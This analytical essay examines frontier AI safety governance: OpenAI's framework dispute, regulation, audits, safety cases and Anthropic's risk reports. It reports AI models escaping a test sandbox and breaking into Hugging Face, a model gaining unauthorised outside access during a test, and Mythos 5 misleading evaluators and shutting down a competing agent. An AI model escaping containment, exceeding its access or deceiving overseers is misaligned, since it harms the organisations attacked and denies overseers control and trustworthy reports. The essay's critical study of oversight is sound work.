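The dispute was over whether a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to trigger the extra protection. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the protection only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report. The model had not shown long-range autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed.

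Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also thought it was clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the dispute, supports the critics' reading by listing misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a High cyber model. But it adds the word "probably", which gives OpenAI a little support.

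The ambiguity may have been real, but OpenAI resolved it in the document that accompanied the release by choosing the reading under which it had complied. The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. In the same report, it assumed the model had reached High in cybersecurity because it was unsure whether the model had, but left out a safeguard because it was unsure how autonomous the model was. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on measures of autonomy.

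California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Nolan reported no ruling when she returned to the subject in July. A ruling would have settled only the two sides' dispute over what a clause required. Neither side had shown whether GPT-5.3-Codex would deceive its users.

### When the test is the hazard

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, as OpenAI revealed that month. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards to see everything they could do, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach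 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models under evaluation gained access to real organisations.

Much of what the frameworks require concerns release, when outsiders might misuse a model or the model might misbehave at large scale. They also cover theft of the model and some use inside the company. OpenAI's framework went further and required safeguards during development, but only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

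Critics thought the incident showed that at least one of the models was rated wrongly. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, both said the models seemed to meet the published definition of Critical. OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did not answer Fortune's question about the rating. Johnston conceded that the definition was open to some argument, since it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough.

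The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which made OpenAI's February defence much harder to sustain. Whatever GPT-5.3-Codex could do, these models had long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

The more basic problem is that, under the framework, a company tests a model to find out how dangerous it is, and only then must add protection to match. During the test, it has only its prior guess about the danger. Similarly, an engineer who tests the petrol depot's alarm by raising the petrol to the danger mark needs a way to catch the overflow before she knows whether the alarm works. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

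OpenAI had already considered this hazard. Its framework lists the undermining of safeguards among the abilities it studies, and Stelling and colleagues had given OpenAI the highest marks of the twelve both for identifying risks (32%) and for processes against losing control of a model (30%). That doesn't mean a high score is a bad sign, since OpenAI's models are among the most capable and so had more opportunity to escape than most. But the best marks in a weak field gave little protection.

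### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards. One was the Hugging Face incident. The other was a forthcoming model, Astra, which had played no part in the incident but might be the first to reach the Critical level.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin reports that OpenAI required a new monitoring system for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system checks everything a model generates, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current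 Preparedness Framework", and began rewriting the framework.

Defenders of frameworks can point to Astra. In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and paused work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI formally rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*. A published threshold therefore came before an expensive decision, and nobody had to be hurt by Astra first. The July incident must get some of the credit, since it had just made the danger vivid to everyone involved, and it's impossible to say how much OpenAI would have paused without it.

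The episode also showed the problem with leaving the details for later. The 2025 framework described the security measures for a High model, but OpenAI had not yet worked out those for a Critical one. It was still working on them when a model came close to the Critical threshold, sixteen months after OpenAI had set it.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, the company was expanding its duties under the framework while breaking up the team that had done much of the work.

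By autumn, the changes covered the gap the incident had revealed. In September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It also says it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

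All this is OpenAI's own description of its practice, and some of the wording still leaves it room for discretion. For example, the company writes that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. But one of the new measures is harder to turn into a formality. To find evidence that containment fails, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from the test environment. It could publish how often they succeed and what it did each time.

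## Do AI laws and codes of practice reward safe models or complete paperwork?

Companies wrote the first AI safety frameworks voluntarily, and nobody outside could make them keep their promises. Governments have since begun to turn those promises into legal duties. A regulator can check whether a document exists, whether the developer follows it, or how dangerous the model is. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of safety, but it takes far more skill than reading a report.

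The table compares four recent instruments with New York City's older law on hiring software, which has been in force long enough to show results.

| Instrument | What somebody checks | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Reports, whether the developer follows its framework, and the model if necessary | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
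| California's SB 53 | Published documents and whether the developer follows them | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published documents and whether the developer follows them | State attorney general and a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Whether the company's internal controls work | The company's own team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
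| New York City's hiring law | Whether the employer published an audit | City consumer agency | $1,500 per violation |

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

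Some of these duties go beyond publishing a document. A framework must cover the risks from models that a developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the developer must review the framework every year. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger. But it does not set a maximum level of risk for a model, so a developer can comply fully and still release a dangerous one.

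The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises that outsiders will test every model before release, then skips one test. Another promises only that it "may consider" outside testing, and does none. Only the first company has broken the law, even though outsiders tested nearly all its models.

SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception is fair, because an honest mistake is not fraud. But it also means that companies aren't penalized for false statements if they honestly and reasonably believed the claims in their paperwork.

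New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the first version of RAISE required outside testing, but the requirement did not survive fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Both laws now leave outside evaluation optional and only require developers to disclose whether they used it.

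Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent audits every year from 2028. How much these audits reveal will depend on their scope. An auditor who only checks that a developer followed its own framework can't correct a threshold that the framework sets in the wrong place.

CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. These failures are a decent defence of the weaker laws, since the realistic alternative may have been no law at all.

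The American laws also leave out many harms. They generally count a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, and apply to more models.

### What following the EU code gives a developer

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes how developers can meet these duties.

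Signing the code is voluntary. By September 2026 the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, and says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance in other ways. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must find its own way to show that it meets them.

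However, the Commission can find that a developer followed every measure in the code and still broke the law. The code's opening objective states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A developer in Europe therefore can't rely on the code in quite the way TEPCO could cite the industry's tsunami method as the accepted standard.

Signing the code can also affect a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets the amount. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, while a single violation of SB 53 would cost it at most $1 million.

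Developers may eventually be able to use a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Whether this would give them stronger legal protection than the code depends on the wording of Article 55 of the Act.

### Clauses that make box-ticking harder

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the process.

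The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from broad types such as risks to public health and drawing on incidents and near misses. Their tests must include open-ended ones meant to find unexpected behaviour. These requirements directly address the problem of standards that omit a hazard, although it is hard to prove that a developer searched half-heartedly.

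The signatory's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, must explain why the risks are acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation "would no longer hold". If any of those conditions arises, the developer has to update the report. Under such a rule, TEPCO might have had to write down in 2002 that its design height assumed no large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima. The government's assessment that year would then have been an obvious reason to revisit the calculation.

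At least once a year, signatories must assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they followed it. They must do so sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. The version of Anthropic's policy that limited its outside reviewer to procedural compliance covered only the second question.

The code also requires some evidence about the model itself. Testers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a plausible attacker could, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if it asks. Five samples are too few to estimate how often a model does something rare, but they could reveal that a test was broken, for instance because the model refused every question and so appeared harmless.

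### Clauses that invite it

The developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk. It must justify the limit and include a safety margin, but the code sets no maximum probability of disaster, and a risk estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". A developer that chose a lax limit could meet it, and the AI Office would have to dispute the justification.

Other clauses reward a company for its management structure. Signatories must define who is responsible for managing risk, and the European Commission presumes that they have done so if, for example, a board committee oversees risk and a senior manager outside product development monitors it. These arrangements are sensible, but the presumption does not depend on whether anyone listens to the senior manager. Boeing also had people whose job was to represent the regulator, and that was not enough to ensure safety. A separate measure on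 giving the people responsible for risk enough staff, money and information makes it harder to comply only on paper.

Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer cannot find any. The developer has to search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the developer finds none, it can release the model without an outside test, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. Since qualified evaluators are scarce, some developers may use this exemption in good faith.

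The largest gap is the exemption for a "similarly safe or safer" model. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its new model scores no higher than an older reference model on lightweight benchmarks and raises no new danger that the developer can foresee. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, even if it never went through the code's process, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model may therefore be exempted by comparison with a model that nobody has judged safe.

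The exemption has a sound purpose, because repeating every test on a slightly smaller version of an assessed model would waste the time of testers, who are scarce. It also won't cover most new flagship models, because they score higher on benchmarks than their predecessors. The danger is that it can exempt models that score no higher but behave differently.

The code's timing may also be a weakness. Developers must run lighter tests throughout development and may continue only if the risks are acceptable, but the full assessment is not due until before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, and one of them had not been released. The code lists sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) among its security measures, but OpenAI's models got out of the one it used.

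### When the regulator can test the model

The EU's strongest protection against mistaking paperwork for safety is in the AI Act, not the code of practice. Article 92, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks.

In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the European Commission's enforcement powers in more detail. Officials can demand the same access that a developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They can make the developer switch off logging that would show what they are testing, so the company has less opportunity to prepare for their questions. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the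 market on preliminary evidence of a violation, before opening formal proceedings.

The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the past 12 months, which is a good safeguard but could rule out some of the few people who know how to do the tests. It can also fine developers that refuse access. These powers make it risky for a developer to submit an impressive report on a model it has barely tested, though how risky depends on how often the AI Office uses them.

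### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems.

The National Law Review points out that the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. The accord does not specify who counts as independent, how auditors should test the controls, or whether anyone must publish the results. The public may therefore have to rely on a company's own claim that it passed.

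The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. It argues that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break them, and it welcomes the freedom to choose an auditor without government licensing. The enforcement argument is plausible but untested, and it has the same drawback as SB 53. Regulators can enforce specific promises more easily than vague ones, and a promise of "robust" controls is vague. Cato itself asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action.

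The accord's one advantage over a law that relies on document checks is that auditors must find out whether a control works. To do that, they have to try it, for example by giving a model a chance to escape and timing the alarm. But nothing in the accord prevents an auditor from reading the company's description of the alarm instead.

### Private verifiers

Few governments employ enough people who can judge a developer's tests. Andrew Freedman, who heads the American AI governance nonprofit Fathom, proposes that the government set safety outcomes and license private firms, called independent verification organisations, to judge the tests. Developers could join voluntarily, and those that a verifier certified would get partial protection from some lawsuits. A verifier could lose its licence if it failed to secure the outcomes. Freedman argues that this would keep technical facts separate from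 political decisions. Competing verifiers would also have a reason to develop better tests.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl compares these verifiers with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans. If one agency would not give a bundle the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor that would. The government recognized the agencies, but penalties came years later and were too small to threaten them. Scholl expects AI verifiers to compete in the same way, by offering the minimum the rules allow, quickly and cheaply.

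He also thinks customers won't correct this. People who buy buildings want strict fire rules because a fire would destroy their own property. But much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people other than the customer, so the customer may prefer a lax verifier.

Withdrawing verifiers' licences after bad outcomes would be a weak deterrent if disasters are rare. Suppose a good verifier certifies models that each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a lax one certifies models with a one in 100 chance. If each verifier covers ten models for five years, the good one has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 61% chance, so the government would more likely than not renew the lax one's licence.

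Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random to stop developers from shopping around, but objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The Gujarat pollution experiment kept some competition by assigning auditors at random and paying the most accurate ones a bonus. But AI has no obvious equivalent of taking a second water sample to check an auditor's work. Regulators could plant a known flaw in a test model and see which verifiers find it, although a verifier that finds planted flaws may not find new ones.

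California has begun by regulating the verifiers. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether evaluators should work inside the companies with the most powerful models, and what should count as an adequate audit.

Evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, an assembly member behind the two laws, says evaluators told her they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". This evidence is second-hand, but it fits what happened in Gujarat before the reform. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments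 pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

Experts disagree about whether to make audits compulsory. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a company tested because the law requires it tends to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade it to make deeper changes. A legal duty could do both, improving the worst companies while making the better ones less cooperative.

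Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audits to come with a label for how much their conclusions are worth. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- At AAL-1, which is about the best that happens now, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation. The paper recommends this soon for the most advanced developers.
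- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would check continuously and could rule out any serious deception by the company.

A high assurance level means that the auditors had good grounds for their conclusion, not that the conclusion was favourable. An excellent AAL-2 audit could find that a company's model is dangerous. If customers begin to treat AAL-2 as a safety grade, they will make the same mistake that other certificates encourage.

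Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, because an audit can become misleading within days. That would have helped with the 737 MAX, whose safety assessment described an older version of the software. The researchers accept that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", and recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI companies, so they have expertise but also stand to benefit from more auditing.

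### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio for the tool. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws, while an employer that uses a fair tool without publishing an audit violates Local Law 144.

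In 2024 Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The researchers called this "null compliance" because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether an employer without a report was breaking the law or had no tool to audit.

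Auditors from the state comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible agency relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about these tools. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

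Frontier model developers would find it harder to go unnoticed, because they are few and well known. But they too decide what a rule covers, as when xAI decided that its honesty limit did not cover coding models. Outsiders rarely have the information to complain about such a decision, so a regulator that waits for complaints is unlikely to learn of it.

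## Would safety cases for AI repeat the Nimrod mistake?

A regulator that cannot test a model has to judge it from what the developer writes. Many AI safety researchers want developers to write safety cases, as oil companies do for their platforms. The Nimrod's safety case failed badly, so it matters what AI safety cases would argue and who would check them.

### What an AI safety case would claim

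In a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer has to argue that a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". The main claim can be quite modest. Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 works on safety arguments, describe an absolute claim, such as that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces, and a marginal claim, that it is at least as safe as the version it replaces. A developer can also claim that a model is safe only within set limits, or that it cannot do the harmful thing at all.

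Marginal claims, which compare a new system's risk with an older one's, are tempting because nobody has to say how much risk is acceptable. But Lee and colleagues found that writers often leave out whether anyone had shown the older system to be safe. No more than a tenth of the works they studied connected their claims to monitoring after release, even though a supplier may change its model without telling the companies that build on it.

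*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, two months after its models broke into Hugging Face. The paper calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

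OpenAI's interim guidelines address some of the faults of the Nimrod safety case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time. Auditors must get enough access to check whether the safety case is correct.

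A dissent helps only if the people in charge act on it. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned OpenAI executives about weak security. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. The three wrote that OpenAI's handling of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI replied that they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers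 after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a frightened colleague's dissent could look much like a satisfied colleague's.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that even following every guideline would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about working from a list of risks, and wanted a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if something stopped it. OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases.

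### "The model follows our framework"

The easiest AI safety case to write would argue that the developer complied with its own framework. Lee and colleagues call this a "guideline-based" argument, a type of conformance argument. They find that 22 of the 112 works make a conformance argument explicitly, and they infer one in about 45 others, though they accept that such inferences are open to bias.

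Applied to a frontier model, the argument is:

1. This model follows our safety framework.
2. No model that follows our framework poses an unacceptable risk.
3. So this model does not pose an unacceptable risk.

An auditor can check most of premise 1 from records, but the argument depends mainly on premise 2. If the company loosens its framework, premise 1 becomes easier to satisfy but premise 2 becomes less plausible.

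A record without catastrophes gives premise 2 very little support. Suppose a company would accept a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per model, and its first 20 models under the framework cause none. At 95% confidence, this rules out only a chance above about 14% per model. Ruling out a chance above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 models without a catastrophe, and the later models would have to be no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

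The company therefore needs evidence that the framework's list of dangers leaves out nothing important, that its thresholds sit below the point where the danger begins, that its tests would catch a model above a threshold, and that the safeguards would then work. To check the tests, for example, researchers could train a model to hide an ability and see whether the testers find it. If each of these four conditions had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%.

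The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this argument whether or not OpenAI was right to rate GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical. If the rating was right, a model that OpenAI was handling under its framework still attacked a real company, which is evidence against premise 2. If the rating was wrong, premise 1 was false and OpenAI did not know it.

### What AI researchers borrowed from older industries

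Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but left out much of the method. AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification no longer applies if the AI versions leave out what those industries do.

In their view, the largest omission is the work done before release. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found no dangerous abilities. Aircraft engineers also rely on their design decisions. For AI, these would include changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or considering the dangers of a new architecture before building it. OpenAI's guidelines, which apply during training, partly meet this objection.

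The York researchers also found technical mistakes. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Kelly had complained of the same gap in older safety cases. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues suggested turning safety arguments into hard standards, which would bring back the rigid rules that safety cases were supposed to improve on.

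Clymer and colleagues also suggested reviewing a "risk case" alongside each safety case, and the International AI Safety Report cited the idea. Feakins and colleagues object that the Risk Case was designed to replace the safety case and was rejected by the Ministry of Defence. Despite that history, a second document arguing that the system is dangerous would counter the confirmation bias that Leveson described, much as OpenAI's dissent is supposed to do.

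Their argument about organisations is stronger. They criticise another group for implying that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. The Nimrod's safety case went wrong largely because of how three organisations behaved, and a more capable system would make such failures more dangerous.

Their own example is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Its main claim is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Below this are two hazards, a model that deceives its developers about its aims and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Each has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The diagram illustrates a method and does not assess a real model. Kelly and McDermid recommended a more modest main claim, that the risks are controlled. The case for copying older industries also depends on safety cases working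 there, and the evidence that they do is thin.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed that companies focus transparency on risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report explains how dangerous a company thinks its models are and why. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt objects to the "epistemic effects" of safety cases, their effects on what people believe, and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. An engineer who has to conclude that an aircraft is safe has a reason to overlook a hot pipe, whereas a risk report can be good even if its conclusion is alarming.

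Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. Like Haddon-Cave's defence, this reply makes it hard for any bad safety case to count against the method. A better defence is that a safety case can prevent a company from going ahead. An oil company may not operate a platform until the regulator accepts its case, but a company can publish a risk report with a worrying conclusion and carry on.

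Anthropic's reports illustrate both points. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". For a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the risk very low but higher than before. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In tests, its Mythos 5 model had misled evaluators about its work and shut down a competing agent. This would have been harder to report for someone who had to conclude that the model was safe. But Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause six months earlier, so the higher rating did not by itself force it to hold anything back.

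### The Nimrod tests applied to Anthropic's August 2026 report

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is structured like a safety case. Its core argument starts on page 25, and eight numbered claims follow, the last on page 65.

**Who wrote it?** Haddon-Cave complained about consultants writing safety cases for aircraft they might never have seen. Anthropic's staff know their models far better than that, but their employer profits from the models. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to share the writing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has tried writing such a report as an outsider. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

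**Does it assume safety?** All eight claims support the conclusion that the risk is low. Anthropic first cites its experience with earlier models as a reason to think severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely (page 39), which resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after thirty years of flying. The next reason, experience with training processes that Anthropic designed to be adversarial (page 40), is better because the results could have been unfavourable. Pages 67 and 68 list four ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

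The claim that "threat modeling is sufficient" (page 63) gets about two pages, compared with nine for the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (page 27). The first claim would be false if the threat modeling had missed a hazard. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it odd that cyberattacks were not among the core threats.

Anthropic also disclosed a fault much like the Nimrod's non-existent fire suppression system. Filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. Anthropic did not know this when it published its February report. It later searched the 133 million exchanges and found no clearly malicious use, but it concluded that other unknown problems of this kind were more likely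 than it had thought. It raised its risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from very low to low but not negligible. The disclosure suggests that Anthropic was not simply assuming its models were safe.

**Do the operators use it?** The engineers who run training and tests are in the position of the Nimrod's crews. They can at least read the report, which is public. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) says its technical employees could read even the redacted parts. But being able to read the report doesn't mean they use it, and it is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

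The report covers the sandboxing of training and evaluations on page 82. That same month, Anthropic discovered that a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January, during a test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident, and that staff found it while collecting transcripts for METR. It was the fourth such incident, and all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. An engineer who checked the connection in January could have found the fault, much as a flight engineer could have corrected the mistake about the Nimrod's duct.

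QinetiQ signed off work on the Nimrod without reading the reports, whereas METR's reviewers did read Anthropic's risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. For an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also used nonpublic evidence and its own measurements of the model. Reviewers who see only the document can find weak reasoning in it, but they cannot check whether, for example, a filter it describes is switched on.

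Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the report assesses, had the widest access of any reviewer. Anthropic gave it internal messages, confidential documents and source code, and it finished in 24 minutes, according to Clubic. In its review, on page 72, it judged the misalignment section an honest account of what Anthropic believed, but objected that one passage was too reassuring because a mechanism for excluding data had repeatedly failed.

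This was a specific and useful criticism. But the Nimrod team also believed the aircraft was safe, so a company can report its beliefs honestly and still be wrong. The hazard under review was that models like Mythos 5 might deceive people, and if Mythos 5 did, its own review would be worth very little.
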